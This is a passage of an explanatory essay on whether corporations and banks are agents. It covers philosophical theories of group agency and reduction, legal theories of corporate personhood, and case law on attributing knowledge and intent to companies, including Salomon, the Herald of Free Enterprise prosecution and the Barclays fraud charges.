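# Corporations and Financial Institutions as Artificial Agents

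## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

Corporations, banks, universities and government departments own property, sign contracts and pursue goals over periods longer than a human career. Lawyers, philosophers and economists disagree about whether such bodies act in their own right or whether "the bank decided" is only shorthand for what certain people did. Philosophers call the first possibility group agency. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as the phenomenon of organized collectives functioning as goal-directed agents over and above their individual members. The disagreement builds on an older debate about whether the social sciences need to mention anything besides individual people. According to the philosopher Jeroen Van Bouwel, that debate was most active around 1900, in the 1950s, and in the 1980s and 1990s.

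Suppose a bank lends to small businesses. Thirty years ago, its credit committee wrote a rule against making loans without property as security. Every member of that committee has since retired or died, and the present directors have never discussed the rule. It is still in the lending manual, and new staff learn it in their first week. Today a loan officer follows it and refuses a loan to a baker who rents her shop and owns no property, even though the officer privately thinks she is a good risk.

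Most people would say that the bank turned the baker down. The officer who signed the letter had no discretion, and the people who wrote the rule had never heard of her. The directors could have repealed the rule, but it never came before them. The natural answer still needs an argument, since a sceptic can reply that the rule survives only because each employee, for his or her own reasons, goes on following it.

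### Five claims about the bank

Someone who says that the bank itself acted may mean any of these:

1. The bank is a legal person. The law allows it to hold rights and duties, own property, and go to court as claimant or defendant.
2. The bank is an intentional agent. It has states that represent the world, states that set goals, and the capacity to act on both. An organized collective that fits this description, and is distinct from its members, is a group agent.
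3. The bank's conduct is irreducible. Statements about its members cannot replace statements about the bank without loss.
4. The bank can be morally responsible. It can deserve blame, which is more than owing compensation.
5. The bank is conscious. It has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the bank. The philosophers' term is phenomenal consciousness.

Legal personality does not bring agency with it. A shell company may hold title to a flat and have no staff, no procedures and no activity until its owner signs a paper, and it is a legal person all the same. (Nor does agency need the law: a smuggling ring can plan and act without any legal existence.)

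Being an agent also doesn't settle whether a firm is reducible to the people in it. Suppose the founder of a small lender makes every decision and three clerks carry out her instructions. The firm has information, aims and the means to act on them, but "the firm wants to leave the mortgage business" just means that the founder wants to leave it.

An organization's conduct can be irreducible to its members' attitudes without being blameworthy. Suppose nobody could explain a bank's lending from the attitudes of its staff, and its procedures used only default rates and returns, so that harm to a borrower could never count as a reason against a loan. Blaming such a bank would make little sense. List accordingly treats moral agency as more demanding than intentional agency.

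A company may receive warnings that its heaters start fires, have a committee whose job is to weigh such warnings, and sell the heaters anyway. If the capacity to weigh moral reasons and act on them is enough for blame, the company can be blamed, but that doesn't imply it is conscious.

These claims are distinct by definition, but a philosopher can argue that one requires another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018), Robert Rupert argues that nothing has intentional states unless it also has experiences, and that groups have none. If he is right, a bank that is not conscious is not an intentional agent either. The claims are easily confused in practice because the same theories are often used to support several of them. *From Legal Fiction to Collective Agency*, for example, examines three contemporary defences of group personhood and finds in them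 both a wish to blame the group itself and an attempt to say what a person is.

### Three ways to reduce a group to its members

The claim about irreducibility needs further splitting, because "reducible" has at least three meanings in this literature.

A group reduces ontologically to its members if it consists only of people and the relations among them. On this view, a bank is just its staff, shareholders and depositors, and the relations among them. Epstein (2014), in *What is Individualism in Social Ontology*, observes that nearly everyone accepts this view, mostly because the alternative looks like a belief in social spirits that live in a separate realm.

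Opinion is divided, however, on explanatory reduction, the claim that the attitudes and actions of individuals suffice to explain what the group does. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit gave an influential reason to doubt it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* illustrates with a rise in crime. One explanation names the people who lost their jobs, grew frustrated and stole. Another cites the rise in unemployment. Both may be true, but only the second conveys that crime would have risen even if other people had lost their jobs instead. Similarly, in the baker's case, "the officer followed the manual" is true but leaves out that any other officer would have done the same. Critics of Jackson and Pettit reply that which explanation matters more depends on what the inquirer wants to know. For example, someone deciding whether to discipline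 the officer needs to know what that officer did, while someone deciding whether to rewrite the manual needs to know that any officer would have done the same.

Suppose the security rule wrongly shuts out a whole district of tenants. Normative reduction holds if all the blame for this divides among individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, almost everyone who writes on the subject can make sense of collective blame as a sum of individual blame, but they disagree about blame that goes beyond what particular members contributed. In 1948, H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" because it condemns people for what others did. David Cooper answered that the blame people direct at clubs and nations does not translate into blame for particular persons, because a club can outlive any given set of members. I don't think this settles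 the matter by itself, because an individualist can blame whoever belonged at the time. Peter French added that some predicates, such as "disbanded" or "passed an amendment", are true only of collectives. That is correct, but "surrounded the building" is also true only of collectives, and nobody infers that the people around the building form a further moral agent.

A person can accept one of these reductions and reject another. Many people hold that a bank is nothing but people related in the right way, that economists still cannot explain its lending without mentioning the bank, and that all the blame for what the bank does belongs to human beings.

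### Why dependence is not yet reduction

Philosophers usually state the ontological thesis precisely in terms of supervenience. A group's attitudes supervene on its members if those attitudes cannot differ unless something about the members differs. The standard example is a football club, which cannot become a golf club while everyone involved keeps exactly the same beliefs, habits and relations to one another.

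A three-member credit committee that decides by majority shows why supervenience falls short of reduction. Four of the eight possible vote patterns approve the loan: all three members in favour, or any two of the three. The votes determine the decision, so the decision supervenes on them. But from the approval alone, no one can infer which of the four patterns occurred. With 21 members, 2²⁰ patterns, just over a million, lead to approval. A real bank can also change its voting rule, committees and staff while keeping the same policy.

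Philosophers call this multiple realization. It blocks reduction on the classic model, named after Ernest Nagel, which requires a law-like link between each social term and one description of individuals. But an individualist can write a shorter description. "More than half the members voted yes" covers all million patterns and mentions only people and their votes. Holists, who think that explanations citing social phenomena are indispensable, can answer that "member" and "vote" already presuppose an institution. Maurice Mandelbaum made the point in 1955 with the example of a bank teller. We can't explain what a teller is without mentioning a bank, or what a bank is without mentioning legal tender and contracts, which need further social terms. Individualists often reply that roles and rules are properties of individuals, or beliefs that individuals hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy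 entry on holism remarks that the two camps then misunderstand each other because they classify the same explanations differently. Few later holists have relied only on the argument that social terms can't be translated into terms about individuals.

A more promising test comes from List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*. They take a cause to be whatever systematically makes a difference to the effect. Suppose Ann and Bashir vote against the baker and Carla votes for her. Had Ann changed her mind, Carla would have changed hers as well, and the committee would still have refused. The exact pattern of votes therefore made no difference to the baker, but the committee's refusal did, since without it she would have had her loan. List and Spiekermann think an explanation has to cite the group-level fact when a regularity would survive such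 changes in the individuals. If it would not, for instance because the outcome depends on one chairman's mood, an explanation in terms of individuals is enough. The test has the merit of making people examine cases, though it relies on a particular view of causation. Opponents object that the underlying facts have already caused whatever a supervenient property seems to cause.

Whether an institution counts as a bank depends on regulators and legislators as well as its own staff, so philosophers often use global supervenience, the claim that any two possible worlds that match in every fact about individuals also match in every social fact. Epstein stresses how weak this claim is. It does not identify which individual facts fix a given bank's policy, and it implies nothing about how to explain that policy.

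Ontological individualism is a weak claim, but it may still be false. Epstein's earlier *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* (2009) argues that facts about people, even combined with their local surroundings and practices, do not fully determine the social facts. Suppose two banks have staff with identical beliefs and habits, none of whom knows the minimum credit score stored in their bank's computer. The score is 600 at one bank and 650 at the other. If the stored number is part of each bank's policy, the banks have different policies even though their staff are alike in these respects. Guala (2022), in *Rescuing Ontological Individualism*, replies that such challenges depend on an inflated notion of a social fact, and that the properties social scientists actually study still rest on individuals. An individualist might also say that someone once typed the number in, which is true, but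 this explains the present difference by what someone did in the past. For group agency, the modest lesson is that files and machines may belong in the description of a bank along with its people.

### Individualism, and what would tell against it

Individualism is the view that social facts should be explained by the attitudes and actions of individual people. It allows that people can be unselfish and closely connected, and that organizations can shape their members and produce results nobody intended. Friedrich Hayek, quoted in *Individualism, Methodological*, thought the task of social theory was to explain order that arises from individual action without anyone's design. Many individualists also tolerate talk of what banks and states do, as a placeholder until there is an account in terms of people. Max Weber gave the classic argument for individualism, which is that people can think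 and form intentions but groups cannot. Some economists went further and treated the firm as a nexus of contracts among the people who supply labour, capital and materials.

It would be evidence for individualism about a bank if new bonuses for loan officers shifted its lending towards the officers' interests while the manual stayed the same, or if its policy changed with each new chief executive. It would be evidence against individualism if the bank's conduct stayed the same through a complete turnover of staff and a change in their opinions, and an observer could predict its decisions from the offices and rules, with little gained by knowing the people. A procedure that regularly produced verdicts no member held would also count against it. The baker's case is harder to classify. The officer's wish to keep her job explains why she obeys the manual, but it would explain her obedience to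 a different manual just as well. To learn why the rule concerns property, one has to consult the manual itself or the people who wrote it thirty years ago, and individualists will base their explanation on those people.

Both sides can agree that banks consist of people, so that fact is not evidence for either. Ordinary speech is weak evidence, because "Microsoft intends to increase profits" could be shorthand for the intentions of managers or shareholders. List offers a stronger argument. He argues that if we must ascribe agency to a collective to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think the agency is real, just as physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they cannot explain certain phenomena without them. Economists do model firms as rational actors, but List's argument applies only if ascribing agency is indispensable to the explanation. An explanation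 that mentions only the bank may just be easier to establish and teach than one that covers four thousand employees, and that convenience does not show that the bank has goals.

Holists also have a regress argument. If explanations improve whenever they move to smaller parts, we should replace explanations about people with explanations about their organs, and those with chemistry. The individualist's best answer is that it is sensible to stop at people because they act for reasons. Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, holds that social agents do too, and that they are capable of the intelligible action that Weber reserved for persons.

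### Crowds, joint action, organizations and markets

Not every collection of people is a candidate for group agency. The pedestrians on a street at noon are a crowd, but attributing beliefs and goals to the crowd doesn't help explain anything. Nineteenth-century criminologists described crowds as impetuous and irrational, but Gabriel Tarde traced these traits to the psychology of individuals and their effects on one another.

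People act jointly when they do something together on purpose, as when two friends walk to a shop or workers go on strike. Margaret Gilbert noticed that if one of the friends wanders off without a word, she has done something wrong, which would not be true if they merely happened to be walking the same way. Gilbert concluded that the two have made a joint commitment. Michael Bratman thinks that interlocking individual intentions, common knowledge of those intentions, and ordinary moral obligations explain the same facts. On either view, people can act jointly without forming a further agent. List attributes the agency in a strike to the strikers themselves.

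An organization adds a decision structure, made up of offices, rules and procedures that turn members' contributions into the organization's decision. This structure lets it keep a policy while its members come and go. It also lets two organizations share all their members and remain distinct, a possibility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social ontology discusses. For example, the same five people might serve as a bank's credit committee and as trustees of its pension fund, and approve a risk in one role that they reject in the other. List also allows for deep conflict inside a group agent, as long as explaining what the group does still requires treating it as an agent.

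A market has many participants, some of them organizations, and no office that decides for them all. Adam Ferguson wrote in 1767 that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design", and the same description fits prices and panics. In a bank run, each depositor may want only to withdraw their savings in time, and together they exhaust the bank's reserves, though no procedure turned their choices into a decision to do so. The company that runs a stock exchange is an organization, with a board and a rulebook, while the trading on the exchange is a market.

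## What the law creates when it makes a corporation a person

The bank that refused the baker is clearly a legal person. It is less clear what the law creates when it makes a corporation a person, and whether that thing could decide anything. In practice, incorporation mostly changes which creditors can seize which assets when a debt goes unpaid, so this section starts with debts.

### What incorporation changes

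Suppose ten friends own a chain of bakeries together, with no special legal form. The ovens belong to all ten. If one friend can't pay her own debts, her creditors can pursue her share of the ovens. If the chain fails to pay for its flour, the supplier can pursue all ten friends for their houses. When one of them dies, his heirs inherit his share of the ovens.

The friends now file founding documents with a registrar, who adds the new company to the register. They transfer the ovens to the company in return for shares. From then on the company owns the ovens, and the friends own only the shares.

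This separation protects the ovens from the friends' personal creditors. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006), in *Law and the Rise of the Firm*, call this protection entity shielding and consider it the one feature every legal entity must have. Its strength varies with the type of entity. In a modern general partnership, the firm's own creditors have first claim on its assets, but a partner's personal creditors can reach whatever is left. In a business corporation, the gambler's creditors can take her shares but cannot force the company to sell an oven to pay them. The personal creditors of a charity's managers and beneficiaries have no claim on the charity's assets.

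Limited liability works in the other direction. The flour supplier can take everything the company owns, but nothing from the friends' houses. Many people regard this as the whole point of a company, but Hansmann and colleagues rank it well below entity shielding. Firms can prosper without it. From 1849 to 1931, for example, each shareholder in a Californian business corporation was liable for a proportional part of its debts. Owners can also get much the same result by contract. English joint stock companies did so before the law made limited liability the default, and some put the word "limited" in their names to warn anyone who dealt with them. (A contract cannot bind a pedestrian whom the bakery's van knocks down, so limited liability towards accident victims does need a law.)

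Contracts alone would not produce entity shielding, because each owner would have a reason to cheat. Suppose the company's lenders would charge £300 a year less if one friend's personal creditors gave up any claim to the ovens, and those creditors would then charge her £100 a year more. The waiver makes the group £200 better off, but she pays the whole £100 and receives only a tenth of the saving, so she gains £70 by leaving the waiver out of her next loan. The other nine can hardly inspect all her loans, and if shares change hands freely they may not even know who their fellow owners are. A rule of property law solves this problem by binding her creditors without their consent.

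The company also has perpetual succession, so it remains the same owner and the same debtor when its members die or sell their shares. It can make contracts and go to court in its own name. *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 2000) argues that for contracts to work, a firm needs people with authority to commit it and a pool of assets that creditors can seize if it breaks a contract. Courts also need attribution rules to determine whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* describes the focus on creditors and separate assets as the dominant view among business law scholars. That view does not require the company to have beliefs or goals of its own.

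### Salomon's company

The classic case is *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd*, which the House of Lords decided in November 1896 and which appeared in the law reports in 1897. Aron Salomon had made boots in London for over thirty years. His sons worked for him and kept asking for a share in the business, so in July 1892 he turned it into a company. The Companies Act of 1862 required seven members, who were Salomon, his wife, a daughter and four sons, with one share each. The company bought the business for more than £39,000, which Lord Macnaghten, one of the judges, thought extravagant. Salomon received about £1,000 in cash, 20,000 further shares, and £10,000 in debentures, which are loans secured on the company's assets. Most of the rest went to pay off the old firm's debts.

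Then the boot trade slumped and workers went on strike. Salomon used the debentures to raise £5,000 from a Mr Broderip, and lent it to the company. By the autumn of 1893 Broderip had sued for his interest, and the company went into liquidation. About £1,055 remained after Broderip's claim, and Salomon claimed it under the debentures. That would leave nothing for the unsecured creditors, who were owed £7,733.

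The trial judge held that the company was Salomon's agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, and that Salomon therefore had to cover its debts. The Court of Appeal also made him pay, but it treated the company as his trustee. The House of Lords reversed both decisions. Lord Halsbury argued that if the company existed in law, the business belonged to it and not to Salomon, and if it did not exist, Salomon had nothing to employ as an agent. The Act required seven shareholders but did not require them to be independent of one another. Lord Macnaghten concluded that a company is in law "a different person altogether" from the people who form it. He thought the creditors had only themselves to blame, though he also called it a great scandal that debenture holders could take everything when a company failed.

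Macnaghten granted that a business may be exactly the same after incorporation as before, with the same managers and the same people taking the profits. Incorporation changed who owned the boots and who owed the money, but Salomon, who held 20,001 of the company's 20,007 shares, still ran the firm. If the company had aims, they were probably his. The case establishes that a company owns property and owes debts separately from its members, but it is no evidence that the company is a separate agent.

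### Four theories of the corporation

The judges decided Salomon's case by reading the statute, and Halsbury said that nothing else could guide them. Other lawyers have developed theories about what kind of thing a corporation is, and an example helps to tell these theories apart. Suppose a medieval brewers' guild has a common chest and elected wardens but no royal charter. The wardens send men to smash a rival's vats, and the rival wants compensation.

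According to the fiction theory, the guild is only a name that lawyers treat as if it were a person. Dewey (1926), in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, credits Pope Innocent IV (reigned 1243–1254) with spreading this theory, if not inventing it. Innocent reasoned that a chapter of clergy has neither a body nor a will, so it cannot commit a wrong or be excommunicated, and any punishment has to fall on its members individually. The jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny defended the theory in nineteenth-century Germany. The theory implies that the rival may sue the wardens, but that the guild itself has done nothing. The lawyer Arthur Machen cast doubt on this implication by pointing out that anyone who can imagine that a corporation is a person can also imagine that it has a mind.

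The concession theory holds that corporate powers come only from a grant by the state. According to Dewey, it arose when national governments were trying to subdue guilds, towns and religious orders. Under this theory, the rival cannot sue the brewers' guild as a corporation, because it has no charter. A concession theorist can accept that the guild is real, and insists only that its legal power comes from the state.

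The most famous description of the corporation as a creation of law comes from Chief Justice Marshall's opinion in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). New Hampshire had enlarged the college's board of trustees, let the state's executive appoint the new members, and set a board of overseers above the trustees. Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible", and wrote that it has only the properties its charter confers. He nevertheless held that the state could not remake the college, because the charter was a contract between the donors, the trustees and the Crown, and the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) observes that earlier scholars found "talismanic meaning" in two sentences of his opinion. Those sentences omit the contract argument on which the college won.

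On the aggregate theory, a corporation is shorthand for its members and the agreements among them. The corporate lawyer John Norton Pomeroy argued in the 1880s that a law which injures a corporation necessarily injures the people who compose it. The economists' picture of the firm as a nexus of contracts is a related view. The theory implies that the rival is really suing the brewers, who should all pay. Dewey objected with the example of married women, who could not make contracts at common law. If several of them had managed to form a corporation, hardly anyone would have denied that it could make contracts, so it would have had a power that none of its members had. Entity shielding is a second difficulty, since the members' agreements could not feasibly produce it. Hansmann and Kraakman keep the phrase "nexus of contracts" but take it literally, so that the firm is the party with whom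 workers, suppliers and customers each make a contract, and that party has to exist before anyone can contract with it. Gindis (2020) notes in *Ernst Freund as precursor of the rational study of corporate law* that legal entity status is prominent in more recent scholarship on the firm.

Otto von Gierke opposed Savigny while Germany was drafting its civil code. His real entity theory holds that an organized group is a living person with its own will, and that the law recognizes this person rather than creating it. If he is right, the guild itself smashed the vats, and the rival should collect from the guild's chest. F. W. Maitland brought the theory to English readers and leaned towards it. But he also supplied some evidence against it, by showing that English trusts had achieved much of what German lawyers wanted from legal personality without the state granting it. Families are also a problem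 for the theory, because they have more unity of feeling and will than most companies but were not legal persons.

Gierke's is the only one of these theories in which a group has a will before the law recognizes the group, so only his would directly support group agency. His theory could also be true of some legal persons but not others, since a bank with forty committees might have a will of its own even if Salomon's company never did.

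### Hobbes on persons and representatives

Thomas Hobbes had already given a different account in *Leviathan* (1651), in which personality depends on representation. He defines a person as someone whose words and actions count either as his own or as those of whomever he represents. In the second case he is an artificial person. A multitude becomes one person when each member authorizes the same representative to act for him. Its unity lies in the representative, since the members may have nothing else in common. Hobbes's main example is the state, which he calls an artificial man. The sovereign, either a monarch or an assembly, acts in the state's name, and each subject is an author of what the sovereign does.

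Hobbes thought that something without a will could be represented, as a rector represents a church or an overseer represents a bridge. The bridge can't authorize anyone, so the overseer's authority comes from the bridge's owner or from the government. Hobbes was hostile to corporations that might rival the state, and compared them to worms in a man's entrails. Like the concession theorists, he wanted the powers of corporations to depend on the sovereign.

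On this account, a monarch's state resembles Salomon's company because one man makes its decisions. An assembly is a harder case, because Hobbes says that the voice of the majority must count as the voice of all. This rule determines what counts as the assembly's decision, but not whether the assembly has a view of its own.

### Dewey's objection to all the theories

The American philosopher John Dewey thought these disputes rested on lawyers' mistaken assumption that something must have a certain inner nature before it can have rights. They had looked for that nature in wills or organisms. Dewey proposed to use "person" for whatever bears rights and duties, and to decide which rights and duties those should be by looking at the consequences.

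He argues from history that every theory has served opposite political ends. Innocent's fiction theory made it easier for the church to reach individuals. In the age of joint stock companies, a body with no soul could escape moral obligations that the law enforced against human beings, and it was hard to reach the "widows and orphans" who held its shares. Some writers called the state a person to put it above the law, and others to hold it responsible in court. Lawyers called trade unions real persons both to make them pay damages and to protect their independence. Lawyers who denied that unions were persons sometimes wanted to obstruct collective bargaining, and sometimes to keep union property safe from lawsuits.

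One can test the argument on two American decisions about corporate rights. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company* (1886) concerned taxes on a railroad's property, including its fences. According to the published summary, corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees every person the equal protection of the laws. But the Court wrote no opinion on that point. Chief Justice Waite had announced before oral argument that the justices all held this view already and did not want to hear the question argued, and the court reporter put his remark into the notes. Pomeroy's aggregate theory would justify the result, since taxing the railroad costs its shareholders money. Gierke's theory would also justify it, if a railroad is a real person. The Court could agree on the outcome without choosing between the two theories, as Dewey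 would expect.

In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court held that corporations may spend their money on election advertisements as freely as people may. The majority opinion never mentions corporate personhood, although *Corporate Person-hood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations* describes a prominent criticism that the Court relied on it in this and later cases. The Court argued partly that a corporation is an association of citizens, which is an aggregate argument, and partly that the worth of speech does not depend on who is speaking. Justice Stevens objected in his dissent that corporations have no consciences, beliefs or desires. He used this to justify restricting corporations, whereas Innocent had used a similar premise to exempt corporate bodies from punishment.

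Dewey's claim holds up well in both cases, though two cases are not many. He may underrate how much a theory helps an advocate whose case is otherwise weak. Courts have also never given American corporations all the rights of natural persons, as the historians Lamoreaux and Novak point out. For instance, a corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination.

None of this refutes Gierke, because a theory can serve opposite ends and still be true. Dewey accepted that people who bind themselves together create a body that differs from the individuals in it. He denied only that this fact settles the body's legal status. If he is right, the converse should also hold, and a group's legal status cannot settle whether it is an agent.

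### From legal person to agent

People nonetheless argue that the law treats corporations as persons, so they must be agents. Written out, the argument needs three premises:

1. Corporations are persons in law.
2. Whatever is a person in law is a person.
3. Every person is an intentional agent.

Conclusion: Corporations are intentional agents.

The first premise is true. The third is plausible, except for newborn babies, if a person is a being that thinks and chooses. The second premise is flawed because it switches from one meaning of "person" to the other. Dewey compares the legal use of the word to calling a wine dry, which does not imply that the wine has the properties of dry solids.

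Other legal persons, like the shell company with its flat, do nothing for themselves. Roman jurists let an estate hold rights between its owner's death and an heir taking it over, and nobody supposed that the estate wanted anything. In Indian law, property that worshippers give to a temple's deity belongs to the deity, and a human manager called a shebait looks after it. A judge can enforce the deity's title without believing, as worshippers may, that the deity acts. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in March 2017. An Indian court declared the Ganges a person the same month, and the Supreme Court of India blocked that ruling in July, but neither decision changed whether the river had goals.

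The Whanganui River also poses a problem for Dewey's account of why trees and molecules aren't legal persons. He says that having rights doesn't change how they behave, but does change how people and corporate bodies behave. The river is a legal person, yet it follows the same laws of physics as before. Its new status changes the behaviour of the people around it, who now have to deal with its guardians.

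Unlike a river, a bank needs no guardian, because it makes contracts through its own directors. A defender of the argument could say that the law would not permit this unless the bank could act. But the difference lies in the directors and their procedures, which one could observe without knowing whether the bank was registered. Salomon's company also had directors and made contracts. Macnaghten stressed that a company has its full powers as soon as it is registered, with "no period of minority", so it may have them before it has decided anything.

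Organized groups can also act without being legal persons. A board of directors usually has no legal personality, although it hires and fires the chief executive and decides which businesses to enter. The railway workers' union in the Taff Vale case was not a corporation either, but it had officers and funds and ran a strike. In 1901 the House of Lords allowed the railway company to sue the union. If the union was an agent, it was one before that ruling. A statute that made an AI system a legal person would determine what property and debts the system could have, but not whether it had goals.

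### What legal personality adds

Legal personality makes some kinds of agency much easier to sustain. An unincorporated gang has to keep its money in somebody's name. If the treasurer dies, his heirs may claim it, and if he goes bankrupt, his creditors will. The gang may therefore lose the means to carry out its plans whenever it loses a member. An incorporated bank keeps its money when a director dies, and a shareholder who wants to leave normally has to sell her shares to someone else because she can't withdraw a portion of the bank's assets.

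The same arrangement makes long promises credible. Suppose the bank that refused the baker promises another customer a fixed interest rate on her loan for 25 years. Most of the people who approved the loan will leave before it ends, and the customer has no reason to find out who they were. The promise binds the bank, and if the bank breaks it, she can sue and collect from the bank's assets. Depositors rely on the bank in the same way. Marshall thought corporations existed chiefly so that a succession of people could pursue one object "like one immortal being".

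The law thus creates a lasting entity that can hold assets, owe debts and be bound by commitments. An organization that pursues goals for longer than a human career will usually need one, or a substitute such as a trust. It also needs a way to form goals and keep to them, which registration does not provide.

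## How courts decide what a company knew or intended

Companies can commit some offences regardless of what anyone in them was thinking, but fraud requires dishonesty, and many other crimes and civil wrongs require knowledge or intention. To decide whether a company is liable for one of these, a court needs an attribution rule, which determines whose state of mind counts as the company's. The easiest case is a board vote: if a bank's directors resolve to deceive borrowers, the bank intends to deceive them. Most corporate wrongdoing is never put to a vote, so courts and legislatures have developed other rules.

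Each rule implies a theory of where a company's mind is located. Judges and legislators mostly chose these rules for practical reasons, so a rule's success in law is poor evidence that its theory is true. The cases are still useful because they record in unusual detail who in an organization knew what.

### The directing mind

For most of the twentieth century, English courts treated what a company's few most senior people knew and intended as what the company knew and intended. The leading case is *Lennard's Carrying Company v Asiatic Petroleum* (1915). A ship with defective boilers ran aground and its cargo of benzine burned. By statute, a shipowner did not have to pay for cargo lost in a fire that happened without his "actual fault or privity". Because the owner was a company, and a company has no more a mind of its own than a body of its own, Viscount Haldane reasoned that the court had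 to find the person who was its "directing mind and will". That person was Mr Lennard, the director who managed the ship. The company had to pay because it failed to show that he was free of fault.

The same idea helped the company in *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass*, which the House of Lords decided in 1971. A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a shilling off. When the discounted packets ran out, an assistant put out full-price ones, and the shop's manager failed to notice. A misleading price was an offence unless the company had taken proper care and the fault lay with "another person". The judges held that the manager was another person because he ran one of several hundred shops and carried out instructions from above. His carelessness was therefore not Tesco's, and Tesco had taken proper care because it had a sound system for supervising him.

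The rule favours large companies, so it works much better for a small business like Salomon's boot company than for a supermarket chain. In a big company, many layers of staff separate the directors from the work, and the directors are unlikely to know what goes wrong at the bottom. A grocer who owns a single shop and serves at the till would have been guilty if they had made the same mistake.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

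On 6 March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with its bow doors open. As the ship gathered speed, water poured onto the vehicle deck, which had no dividing walls to stop it from rushing to one side. The ferry capsized just outside the harbour, and 193 people died.

The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin and did not hear the call to his station. The bosun had been on the vehicle deck shortly before, but he did not think closing the doors was part of his job. The chief officer was supposed to make sure someone closed them, but his orders also required him to be on the bridge at about the same time. He left when he thought he saw the assistant bosun coming. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and under the company's standing orders he assumed the ship was ready for sea unless someone told him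 otherwise.

The official inquiry, under Mr Justice Sheen, also examined the managers on shore. Another of the company's ferries had sailed with open doors in 1983, again because an assistant bosun had fallen asleep. In 1985 one of the captains asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. Managers circulated his request with jokes in the margin, and one asked whether the captains also needed an indicator to show whether the storekeeper was "awake and sober". The company fitted such lights to the *Herald*'s sister ships within days of the disaster. Sheen blamed several of the crew but traced the underlying faults to management, and wrote that "the body corporate was infected with the disease of sloppiness".

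An inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing that October. During the inquest, some of the bereaved families had gone to the High Court to challenge the coroner's decision to rule out a manslaughter case against the company. Lord Justice Bingham was inclined to think that a company could commit manslaughter, but he would not allow a case built by adding up different people's failings, because evidence against one defendant cannot strengthen the case against another.

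In 1989 prosecutors charged the company, by then renamed P&O European Ferries (Dover), and seven individuals. Mr Justice Turner confirmed that English law allowed the charge against the company. But the prosecution had to prove that a directing mind of the company was personally guilty. At that time, this meant showing that the risk of sailing with open doors would have been obvious to a careful person in his position. Experienced captains testified that the risk had never occurred to them. In October 1990 Turner directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants, and the prosecution dropped its case against the other two.

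Bingham's argument has some force. If five managers are each slightly careless, none of them has committed manslaughter, and it is not obvious how their small faults add up to a serious crime. (Whether this leaves some of the blame belonging to no one is the problem of responsibility gaps.) But the directing-mind rule wrongly led the court to look for the fault in individual managers. Sheen had found an unclear division of duties, a reporting system in which silence counted as good news, and a habit of laughing at warnings. Replacing any one manager would probably not have fixed these faults.

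Reform took another seventeen years. In the meantime, in 1994, a small activity centre became the first English company convicted of manslaughter, after four of the teenagers it had sent canoeing in Lyme Bay drowned. The old rule worked in that case because the managing director was himself guilty. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed the need to find one guilty person. An organization now commits the offence if the way it manages or organizes its activities causes a death and falls far below what could reasonably be expected. The failings of senior management must be a substantial part of the breach, and jurors may consider "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" that encouraged it. Gross carelessness doesn't require anyone to have known or intended anything, so the Act doesn't help courts with fraud, where they must still decide what the company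 knew or intended.

### Rules fitted to the statute

Judges also tried to loosen the directing-mind rule. In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995), two investment managers used their authority at Meridian to buy 49 per cent of a listed New Zealand company. New Zealand law required anyone who acquired a substantial holding to give notice as soon as they knew of it. The managers knew, but Meridian's board did not.

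Lord Hoffmann, writing for the Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, asked whose knowledge was meant to count under the statute. The statute's purpose was to let the market find out quickly who was buying. If only the board's knowledge counted, a company could escape the duty to disclose by monitoring its investment managers as little as possible. He therefore treated the senior manager's knowledge as Meridian's. Hoffmann thought the court in *Lennard's* had also been interpreting a particular statute, and that later lawyers had mistaken its interpretation for a theory of corporate minds. He wrote that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only the applicable rules.

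John Aquino, the president of a Canadian construction company, took large sums from it through false invoices. After the company became insolvent, its creditors could recover the money under one provision only if the company had intended to defraud them. In 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada counted Aquino's intention as the company's own, even though he had been stealing from it. According to Lexpert, the court directed judges to apply attribution "purposively, contextually, and pragmatically", and held that the usual exception for fraud did not apply to such claims.

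Under Hoffmann's approach, companies may find it hard to predict whose knowledge will count against them, because judges can disagree about what a statute is for. The approach also makes a poor theory of mind, because a company could know of a purchase under securities law and, at the same moment and with the same staff, be ignorant of it under another statute. That is tolerable if "the company knew" only means that a legal consequence follows, which is roughly how Dewey treated the word "person".

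### From directors to senior managers

The older rule remained in force for serious crimes, as a case against Barclays showed. During the 2008 financial crisis, the bank raised billions of pounds from investors, including Qatar. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud in England, alleged that Barclays had paid Qatar extra fees and disguised them as payments for advice.

In *SFO v Barclays PLC and others* (2018), Mr Justice Jay dismissed the charges against the bank at Southwark Crown Court. Chambers' *Corporate criminal liability and the Barclays judgements* explains that he found several of the accused had authority to negotiate with investors, but only the board, its finance committee or the group credit committee could commit the bank to the deal. The negotiators were therefore not its directing mind. Lord Justice Davis refused to revive the case in the High Court in *The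 Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor* (2018). According to Red Lion Chambers, he agreed that any dishonesty by "JV and CL" could not extend to the board, or through it to the bank.

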